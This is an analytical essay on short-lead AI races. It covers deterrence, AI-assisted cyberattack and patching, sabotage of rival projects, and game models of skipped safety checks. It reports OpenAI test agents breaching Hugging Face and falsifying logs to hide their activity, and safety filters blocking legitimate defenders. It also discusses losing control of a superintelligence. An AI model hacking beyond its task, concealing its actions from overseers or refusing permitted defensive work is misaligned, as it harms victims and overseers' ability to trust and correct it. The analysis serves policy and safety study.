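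The *Second Strike* essay argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time to improve its own AI and protect its arsenal. China could probably use that time well against the United States because it has its own AI industry. Russia has almost none, so its weapons might only postpone its decline, and smaller nuclear powers would be in even more danger. In a race between projects a few days apart, both sides would be in China's position, with advanced AI of their own to improve.

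### Knowing that the advantage is real

A state might be able to disarm its rival without being sure of it, or might wrongly believe that it can. Nobody can rehearse an attack on every enemy submarine. Winter-Levy notes that hackers can't safely test an attack on a real nuclear command network either, because the attempt might look like the start of a war. They would have to practise on a model based on their limited knowledge of the secret network.

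Lalwani imagines telling the American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system is usually accurate and that no decoy had fooled it. If leaders thought there was a one in ten chance that they had missed a fatal flaw in the system, they would lower a claimed 99 per cent chance of success to about 89 per cent. A secret project that had skipped tests to get ahead would have even less reason to trust its model.

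This uncertainty also makes it hard to win without fighting. To force a rival to surrender, the state would have to convince the rival's leaders that their nuclear weapons no longer work as a deterrent. A bare claim would sound like a bluff, but proof would show them what to change. If the state listed the positions of their submarines, for example, the submarines could move within hours.

Doubt might therefore prevent an attack even if the advantage were real. But leaders can also trust new technology too much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a cycle in which people first overestimate a technology and later may underestimate it. A three-day-old model is at the start of this cycle, when people tend to stop looking for the machine's errors (automation bias).

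In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alert to be a malfunction and told his superiors. That system didn't use machine learning, but an AI trained to detect nuclear attacks would have a similar weakness, because it would have to learn mostly from simulated attacks. An AI trained to plan a disarming strike would have no real examples to learn from.

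A short lead makes this mistake more dangerous because there is less time to catch it. A government with a two-year lead could spend months looking for flaws in its plan. If the lead were only three days, it would be over before the checks were finished, so a leader who believed in the advantage would have to act without knowing whether it was real.

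## Whether defenders could hold with a few days' lead

Three days is too short to build weapons or move armies, so a state trying to exploit a very short lead would probably attack through software. The defenders would only have to keep their essential networks running, or restore them before the attacker did anything permanent, until their own AI was as good as the model behind the attack.

### Three days, three weeks and three months

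The estimates in this table are rough. They assume that the defenders have had a warning and that the attack hasn't started.

| Measure | Three days | Three weeks | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix software flaws | Repair a few vital systems whose owners control the code | Write patches for many serious flaws | Install most of those patches |
| Disconnect critical systems | Cut remote access where a plan exists | Find forgotten connections | Redesign networks to work in isolation |
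| Raise military alert | Disperse forces and send submarines to sea | Call up reserves | Change plans and retrain crews |
| Warn allies | Tell their leaders | Share models and patches | Build joint defences |
| Move compute to defence | Ration customers and reassign chips | Pool chips between companies | Install chips already on order |

Disconnecting systems from networks is the fastest strong measure, and it suits a short lead unusually well. A power company might manage for three days without remote access to its equipment, but probably not for three months. However, defenders wouldn't know how long the rival's lead was, so they couldn't plan when to reconnect.

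Disconnection also does little about attackers who are already inside. US intelligence agencies have confirmed extensive Chinese break-ins at American critical infrastructure, according to Withers (2025) in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. The agencies think the hackers are preparing for sabotage in a crisis. Disconnection would cut the link to human operators that most intruders need today, but Withers expects more adaptable AI to need that link much less.

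The other measures have drawbacks too. A rival might mistake a military alert for preparation to attack. Warning allies takes only a phone call, but if the information came from a spy inside the secret project, telling thirty governments could expose the spy. Moving compute to defence takes chips away from research, though a country with plenty can spare them. A company with five times its rival's chips could give half of them to defence and still have two and a half times its rival's total for research.

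### Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them

There are measurements of how fast defenders can repair software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search important software for flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic had held the model back from the public because it was so good at hacking. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May.

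Repairs came much more slowly, with serious flaws taking two weeks on average to patch. Some maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many open-source projects depend on a few developers, which helps to explain the delay. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites a study by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94 per cent of the widely used open-source projects it examined, fewer than ten developers had written over 90 per cent of the code added in a year.

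A patch protects only the people who install it. In a yearly study of data breaches by Verizon, an American telecoms company, the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The organisations in the study had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that the US government lists as already in use by attackers. The data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted discovery of flaws, so AI didn't cause these delays.

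Adding two weeks to 43 days suggests that defenders normally need about 57 days, or eight weeks, from finding a flaw to having the repair in place. This estimate is crude because it combines an average and a median from different sources.

Meanwhile, the backlog of unpatched flaws is growing. Openwall (2026), a software security site, recorded that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities by 22 May, of which 97 had patches. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087, and maintainers had patched 629. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. Anthropic had almost 38,000 candidate flaws in total, but outside experts had checked fewer than 6,400.

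The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. Some maintainers ship repairs without announcing them, and some of the reports may be false alarms. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's and maintainers' severity ratings for the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Garrity's employer sells information about software flaws, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the maintainers know their own programs. He also found that Anthropic's totals didn't match its published list, which showed 202 fixed flaws against a headline figure of 421. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought something was "fishy" about the data and objected to how much Anthropic was withholding.

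Repairs can go much faster when the software's owners make them. Anthropic says companies used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. OpenAI describes a five-day sprint in which security researchers and open-source maintainers together added dozens of patches to several projects. A government could organise many such sprints at once, though getting everyone to install the patches would still take longer.

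### How much three days are worth

Suppose both sides find the same flaw as soon as their models are good enough, and the attacker can use it immediately. The flaw is then open to attack for the repair time minus the defender's lead.

| Time to repair | Defender three days ahead | Level | Defender three days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 days | 54 days exposed | 57 days | 60 days |
| 14 days | 11 days exposed | 14 days | 17 days |
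| 5 days | 2 days exposed | 5 days | 8 days |

At the normal repair time, a three-day lead makes little difference to how long defenders are exposed. If they could repair everything in five days, being three days behind would leave them exposed for four times as long as being three days ahead. A short lead therefore helps most when a defender can already repair its software quickly. With a three-month lead, a defender could finish repairs before the attacker found the flaw, even at the normal speed.

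The assumption that attackers find every flaw at once is pessimistic. But defenders can also lose their lead by publishing a patch, because it shows attackers where to look. The software industry therefore usually waits about 45 days after a patch comes out before publishing the details of the flaw. If the projects were only days apart, each patch might point the other side's AI to a flaw, since it could compare the old and new code within minutes.

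### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Withers thinks AI has so far helped defenders on balance, but he gives several reasons this might change. He says he spends more time on the attackers' possible gains because they would be so destabilising, not because the evidence for them is stronger.

His most original argument is that the cost of running AI models favors attackers. Traditional security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine, which suits defenders because they have so many machines to protect. But the best AI models are expensive to run, and they often do better the longer they work on a problem. An attacker can spend its whole budget on a few targets, while a defender has to spread its budget over everything.

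Suppose a defender has five times as much compute as an attacker and divides it equally among 100 systems. If the attacker uses all its compute against one system, it will have 20 times as much compute there as the defender. The defender could match the attacker only by concentrating its compute on its five most important systems, and it would have to guess correctly which ones to protect.

The cost problem is worst when the lead is short and both sides are using their newest models. Withers estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year, so defenders could afford to run last year's best model almost everywhere. At that rate, however, a model gets only about 2 per cent cheaper in three days.

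Withers also expects automation to help attackers. Cyberattacks run quickly once launched, but sophisticated ones take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which he thinks helps explain why Russian cyberattacks played only a modest part in the war in Ukraine. A state usually has to break into its targets long before it knows which ones will matter. An AI that could do all the work itself might shorten this preparation enough for a state to choose its targets after a crisis began. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) claims that AI is already speeding up attacks from months to hours, although the study's figures mostly predate the newest models.

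Reliability also matters more to defenders than to attackers. An attacker may not care if its AI crashes a stranger's computer, but patients could die if a hospital's AI installs a faulty repair or wrongly shuts down a ward's network. Defenders therefore want to test their AI's work before relying on it, which slows them down.

The main argument for defenders is that they can search their own code before anyone attacks it, with the original source files and the people who wrote them. They can also share tools and information about attacks openly, whereas an attacker has to work in secret. Once a program's maintainers fix a flaw, every user can install the repair, so the defender in the example above might not have to search 100 systems separately. If all 100 run the same software, one thorough search covers most of them. AI can also watch a network around the clock and respond at the speed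 of an automated attack, which human staff can't do.

But the large number of flaws weakens this case. Withers describes modern software as so "dense" with flaws that nobody can find and fix them all. If an attacker knows of 50 flaws and each has a 90 per cent chance of having been fixed, the chance that all 50 have been fixed is about 0.5 per cent. The defenders' best hope may be to stop an attacker after it has broken in.

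### What AI attackers can do in simulations

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far a model can get after a break-in. Its simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

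A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the simulation in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. Ten attempts is a small sample, and if the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good, the newer one would still have come out at least this far ahead nearly one time in five. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

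The simulated networks were much easier to attack than well-protected real ones. They were small, no one was defending them, and the models started with network access. The models also faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI says it can't tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Active defenders could make a big difference, because a long attack gives them many chances to notice it. If each of the 32 steps had an independent 2 per cent chance of setting off an alarm that stops the attack, the attack would succeed about 52 per cent of the time. With a 10 per cent chance per step, it would succeed only about 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, an attacker that targeted 1,000 networks would still get into about 34 of them, which might cause a lot of damage but would be far from disabling a country.

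These tests are also relevant to Withers' argument about cost. AISI let the models process up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the models' results were still improving at that limit. An attacker willing to spend more on each target would probably do better.

AISI's other measurements suggest that three days make little difference at the present pace. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, a model three days ahead could handle tasks about 1.5 per cent longer. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than the trend predicted, and AISI didn't know whether progress had sped up or these two models were exceptions.

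### If the defender is ahead by days

A defender that leads by three days has a slightly better model and no obvious reason to hurry. If it doesn't know about the secret project, it will probably spend those days testing the model and preparing to sell it, and it might never learn that it was in a race.

If it does know, it has to get the model to the people who run important networks. So far this has taken weeks or months. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 organisations started in April and the company added about 150 more in June. OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, gives approved defenders stronger cyber models with fewer restrictions. By June OpenAI had arranged access for Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions.

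Daybreak has produced some useful results. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's engineers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work, to find two serious flaws in the Chrome browser, which Google has since patched, and three critical flaws in a popular database. OpenAI also says that defenders using its Codex Security tool had fixed more than 500,000 findings by June, but that count was made by software, and human reviewers had marked only about 70,000 as fixed. Quartz (2026) reported in May that OpenAI credited the tool with a little over 3,000 fixes for flaws of high or critical severity, so most of the 500,000 were probably minor.

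There is some evidence from outside the AI companies that the discovery of flaws has sped up. Epoch AI has studied a rise in flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations, such as Microsoft and Google, and thinks easier discovery is almost certainly at least part of the explanation.

Access to frontier cyber models is still far from universal. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that "too many defenders" lacked it, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that leading models often refused defenders' requests for help. OpenAI has since promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, critical infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers. That is fast for a programme this size, but defenders with three days' warning would need access much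 sooner.

These programmes could still help in a short race, because they settle in advance who can have a dangerous model and on what terms. OpenAI's partners, for example, work under safeguards such as identity checks, logging and limits on what they may test. On the first day, a company could give a new model to organisations it had already approved. But every organisation with access is another place where the secret project might copy the model's outputs or get access to its weights, so a defender that shares its model widely may lose its lead sooner.

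### If the secret project is ahead by days

The secret project has the advantage of surprise, which Christiano thinks matters a great deal. In the 2014 discussion under Grace's notes, he suggested that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world. He said he would be "quite surprised" if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible, unless AI made a rapid and unexpected jump. Governments and companies have begun to prepare, but a project hidden in another state might produce such a jump.

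The attacker would still have only three days to cause lasting harm. After that, the defenders' AI would match the model that attacked them, and they could use it to search for the same flaws and remove the intruders. If progress is steady, the attacker's next model would be only slightly better, so most of its advantage would be gone. Lasting harm in so short a time is much more plausible in networks the attacker has already broken into.

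The defenders might lose several of those days working out what was happening. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, though Hugging Face later dated the first activity to 9 July, according to Alo's *AI se otrgao kontroli!*, a Serbian article based on Politico's reporting. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent but not whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

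OpenAI didn't know either. According to a timeline compiled from an OpenAI presentation (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026), the company asked Hugging Face on 16 July whether the attack had affected OpenAI. It identified an attack on its own systems on 19 July, and on 20 July it realised that this and the Hugging Face breach were the same incident. That was nine days after 11 July and four days after the public disclosure. The full technical reports came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

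Suppose a rival was three days ahead and defenders took nine days to identify it. The defenders would have a model as good as the one used against them after three days, six days before they knew who had used it. A hostile state might take longer than that to identify. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done and good reason to help Hugging Face, whereas a state would hide its records and might try to make another country look guilty. But intelligence agencies would investigate an attack on a country much harder than an attack on one company, and they might already suspect a particular state.

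Hugging Face stopped the attack without needing to know who was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Defenders can close accounts, replace passwords and disconnect machines whoever the attacker is. They need to identify the attacker mainly to retaliate, make threats or convince allies, so slow identification hinders deterrence more than repair.

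The case also shows how a country with better AI could fail to use it. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, but safety filters stopped the leading models it tried first from examining the attacker's code. It switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines. iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* reports that the company advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and installed before an incident. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, but in a three-day race this access might have come too late.

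### If neither side is ahead

Two equally good models would probably find many of the same flaws, so compute and preparation would matter more than cleverness. The defender in the usual scenario has far more chips and can use them to search its own software for flaws, watch its networks and rebuild whatever the attacker breaks. Its allies can search different programs and share the results. A secret project would have to do almost everything alone, and if it attacked first, it would need to keep enough compute to protect its own systems from retaliation.

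The attacker could still choose when to strike, such as on a holiday weekend or when the other side was busy with another crisis. It could also spend months choosing targets, while the defender had to protect everything. More compute wouldn't fully make up for this if the defender had to spread it too thinly, as in Withers' argument about cost. A defender might do better to accept that many ordinary systems will fail and concentrate on the few it needs to govern, communicate and keep the power on.

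Much of the useful preparation doesn't require advanced AI. Anthropic recommends measures that work even if no patch arrives in time, such as safer default settings, requiring more than a password to log in, and keeping detailed records of activity. These matter because attackers got in through software flaws in only 31 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's study, so patching every flaw would still leave them able to steal passwords and deceive employees.

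Governments can prepare too. Mitre told the Senate subcommittee that the United States should have plans ready in case China got ahead by surprise. For a lead of only a few days, a plan would have to settle who can order a power company to disconnect, which allies to call and how much of the country's compute to move. It should also include practice at restoring essential systems from backups. An organisation that can restore them in two days could recover before a three-day lead ended, while one that needs three weeks would still be offline long after its country's AI had caught up.

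## Sabotage, preventive attack and pressure to cut corners

A government that fears losing the race to superintelligence can attack its rival's project or speed up its own by skipping safety checks. Both could happen before anyone has a decisive advantage and could turn out badly for everyone.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any such attempt before it could succeed. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the other side would retaliate.

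*Superintelligence Strategy* gives rivals two reasons to sabotage a state's AI project. The state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and use the AI to dominate them. The paper also argues that sabotage is fairly easy, so the threat already exists whether or not any government has made it a policy.

The attacks could escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying to find out what its rival is building. It could then secretly sabotage the project, for example by having an insider tamper with the training data, or by hacking a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it. After that it could bomb the data centre, although the paper says this would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, it could threaten targets that have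 nothing to do with AI.

For this to deter anyone, each side must see enough of the other's work to know when to act, and must know roughly how the other would respond to its own. The paper therefore recommends that governments explain their escalation steps in advance and make data centres more transparent. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. Nobody can threaten a project they don't know about, so the leaders of a secret project would hold back only if they expected their rivals to find it.

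A short lead makes sabotage more attractive. An attack that stopped a rival for 30 days would turn a three-day deficit into a 27-day lead. Both sides know this, so each has a reason to strike first. But the attack would have to stop the project almost completely. By the earlier estimate, halving a project's chips slows its research by only about a quarter, so an attacker three days behind would need nearly two weeks to catch up after destroying half the chips. Any weights the project had stolen would probably survive as backup copies.

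### Would the threat keep the peace?

MAIM would punish research, whereas nuclear deterrence punishes an attack that everyone can recognise. Arnold and MIRI have objected that governments might fail to notice the research or disagree about how dangerous it was. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* treats MAIM as a threat of preventive war and proposes that great powers rely instead on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. RAND's AGI Rideout strategy also emphasises resilience. It would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

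Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only while each side's data centres remain vulnerable. A state that protected its data centres well enough could race without fear of sabotage. Its rivals might therefore attack before the protection was finished.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that these problems would exist without MAIM too. They are right that governments would consider sabotage even if nobody had named the strategy. This makes the threat of sabotage credible, but it can still provoke the war it is supposed to prevent.

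If the takeoff lasted months or years, as they expect, a government could start with small acts of sabotage and see whether they worked. If the race came down to days, the government would have to act immediately, and it might choose violence because it would have no time for a second attempt.

### When a preventive attack looks tempting

Governments have previously considered attacking rivals to stop them from gaining a new weapon. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the usually pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States attacked neither country, although it had far more nuclear weapons than either at the time.

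*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), examines what would push leaders towards attacking an AGI project. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, the race could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for anyone advising governments, because leaders need to know how much AI could change the world, but telling them might make an attack more likely.

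Whether a government bombs a rival's project could depend heavily on how dangerous it believes the project is. As a rough example, suppose it gives the project a 20 per cent chance of leading to domination. It thinks bombing would cut this to 5 per cent, but would also carry a 10 per cent chance of starting a major war, which it considers as bad as domination. Bombing would then reduce the combined risk of domination or war from 20 to about 15 per cent.

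A more sceptical government might put the chance of domination at 8 per cent and think that bombing would cut it to 2. With the same risk of war, bombing would raise the total danger from 8 to about 12 per cent. But if a secret cyberattack could do the same damage with a 1 per cent chance of war, the total danger would fall to about 3 per cent, and even this government would be tempted. Either kind of attack would mostly just delay the rival, which could rebuild.

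### How racing could provoke a war

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions used to justify racing to superintelligence also give a rival reason to attack. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. If so, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres and chip factories to stop it. It could use hackers, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and gamble that the war would stay limited.

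The rival would have to attack before the superintelligence was ready. If the rival could still deter its enemy after that point, the enemy's advantage would not be decisive.

The paper allows three exceptions, in which a state might race without much risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, it might keep the project secret, or its rivals might think they could still win. The paper argues that secrecy is probably impossible for a project of the necessary size. However, a project that hid only its progress might benefit from both secrecy and a close race, because its rivals would believe they were ahead. The danger of war would rise sharply if they discovered they were behind.

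This argument is conditional on superintelligence being decisive, which the paper doesn't try to prove. A government that expects only an ordinary lead has less reason both to attack and to race.

The paper concludes that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one state.

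| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

On these numbers, the state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is below one in three. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing alone would be worth more than 4, so the state would do better to race whether or not its rival did.

In a trust dilemma, even a rumour of a secret project could start a race if it pushed a state's estimate of the chance that its rival is racing above one in three. *The Manhattan Trap* recommends inspections to prevent this and predicts that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That seems too optimistic if the project can use the same data centres as an ordinary cloud company.

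### How a close race reduces safety

States could also cause a disaster without attacking anyone. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI is safe, and an unsafe AI is a disaster for everyone.

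A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two projects, a full set of safety checks takes 100 days, and each day of checks removes one percentage point of risk. A company is 30 days ahead of a state project, and both sides know this. Hostility is 0.5, so the state values a safe AI built by the company half as much as a safe AI of its own. If the company spends 70 days on checks, its AI will be safe with a probability of 0.7, which is worth 0.35 to the state. But the state could win by spending just under 40 days on its own checks, and that is worth almost 0.4 to it, so it races.

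If the company spends only 60 days on checks, the state values losing at 0.3. To win, the state would have to spend just under 30 days on checks, and winning that way would be worth slightly less than 0.3, so it lets the company win. The company can therefore spend at most 60 days on checks and has to accept a 40 per cent risk of disaster.

In general, the number of days the leader can spend on checks is its lead divided by e, up to the full 100 days. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster.

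| Lead | Hostility 0.1 | Hostility 0.5 | Hostility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 70% | 94% | 97% |
| 30 days | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 100 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These risks are so high partly because the model assumes that an AI built without checks is certain to cause a disaster. If the risk without checks were only 10 per cent, a state with hostility of 0.5 would always rather skip its checks than lose. The company could then spend only the length of its lead on checks. A three-day lead would leave a 9.7 per cent risk of disaster, and a 30-day lead 7 per cent. Both sides would be more careless than in the original model, but the overall risk of disaster would still be lower.

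Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Suppose neither project knows who is ahead, only that each could be anywhere within a range of 100 days. With hostility at 0.5, both would do all 100 days of checks, because skipping a day would rarely change the winner. With five projects instead of two, each would have less chance of winning and would do only 40 days. But two projects that knew they were three days apart would be in the 94 per cent cell of the table.

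If the state's project is well hidden, the company will think it has no rival and do all 100 days of checks. A state three days behind can then do almost 97 days of checks and still win, with about a 3 per cent risk of disaster, so in this case secrecy makes the AI safer.

### Laggards that gamble

In the Armstrong model, a project that is far enough behind gives up. With hostility at 0.5, a state 50 or more days behind would let the company finish all its checks and win. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, concludes instead that a competitor far behind may take more risk than one close behind.

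Luck is one reason this might happen. In the next example, luck changes the gap between the two finish dates by an amount with a standard deviation of 40 days. The company does all its checks. The state, which cares only about winning safely, can save 40 days by skipping some of its own, but if it then wins, there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

| State's lag | Chance of a safe win if careful | Chance of a safe win if it skips checks | Chance of disaster if it takes the better option |
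|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| 60 days | 7% | 12% | 19% |
| 150 days | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A state 10 days behind has a good chance of winning safely, which it would spoil by skipping safety checks. At 60 days behind, it has little to lose, so it skips them and is more likely to cause a disaster than to win safely. At 150 days behind, it skips them too, but it almost never wins, so its carelessness hardly matters.

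### What spying does to the risk

In the Armstrong model, theft makes a disaster more likely because it shortens the lead. With hostility at 0.5, a theft that cut the company's lead from 30 days to three would raise the risk from 40 to 94 per cent. If the company discovered the theft and hostility rose to 1, the risk would be 97 per cent.

Spies also report how far the other side has got. In the same model, two projects three days apart would face an average risk of about 66 per cent if each knew only its own position. Learning how close the race was would raise the risk to 94 per cent.

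In the example with luck, theft could raise or lower the chance of disaster. If it cut the state's lag from 150 days to 60, the chance would rise from almost nothing to 19 per cent. Cutting the lag from 60 days to 10 would remove that danger, because the state would then have a good enough chance of winning to be careful.

Real AI development probably involves a lot of luck, since training runs fail and a single idea can save months. This is a reason to doubt that a three-day lead would make both sides nearly as reckless as the Armstrong model implies. But the example with luck assumes that the company keeps doing all its checks, and a company that learned a rival had almost caught up might well start skipping some.

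### When neither state controls the AI

The disaster in these models could be an AI that no longer does what its builders want and that they can't stop. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the conditions that would justify racing also make this danger worse. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it. The paper argues that superintelligence would probably be decisive only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is when control would be hardest. A lead of days would therefore matter most when the winner had only days to find out whether its AI was safe.

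In a November 2026 essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Wang, who co-wrote MAIM, found it "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

A project that relied on stolen weights would have particular trouble, because the weights don't come with the victim's test results or any record of the faults its researchers found and how they worked around them. The thief's engineers would probably remove some safeguards and retrain the model to serve the state, which could change its behaviour in ways they didn't intend. If they then used a model they didn't fully understand to design its successor, they would understand the successor even less.

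Companies struggle to control even the models they built themselves. According to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These agents were far from taking over a country, so they are limited evidence about superintelligence. But OpenAI had its models' full training history, and a thief would have less information about them.

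Sabotage could make the problem worse. An attacker that secretly tampered with a rival's training run to make the model useless might instead produce one that was capable but unpredictable. The rival might not notice the fault, especially if it was skipping tests to keep up.

But a thief might steal safety methods along with the rest of the training code, and laboratories could publish theirs. Faster safety checks would help even in a close race. If a full set of checks took 20 days instead of 100, a company with a three-day lead and hostility of 0.5 would still run only six days of checks. Those six days would cover 30 per cent of the work instead of 6 per cent, so the risk of disaster in the Armstrong model would fall from 94 to 70 per cent.

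### What governments have done

The United States and China have started talking about AI risks. According to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, officials held their first dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks in the United States. Later that month, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced that the dialogue would continue. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

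*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements, in which the next exchange was planned "by November 2026" (American) and "in November 2026" (Chinese). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the date as 27 November. It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead.

In November Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the incident channel. He also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

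The experts VOA interviewed about the channel expected it to deal mainly with accidents and attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

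Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be able to launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer, reporting only that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

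The two militaries are also talking. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. These talks could help in a crisis over AI, although that is not their main subject.

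None of these agreements limits AI development or lets either side inspect the other's data centres, and the competition has continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks the September agreements may be close to the most the relationship currently allows. He thinks China is still close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

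The incident channel could still prevent some accidental wars. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese laboratory during a test, China might mistake this for the start of a sabotage campaign, and a quick explanation could stop it from retaliating. But a government that really was sabotaging the laboratory would give the same explanation. A state with a secret project would also be reluctant to report an accident there, because doing so would reveal the project.

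Even an honest warning might come too late in a very close race, given that OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face.
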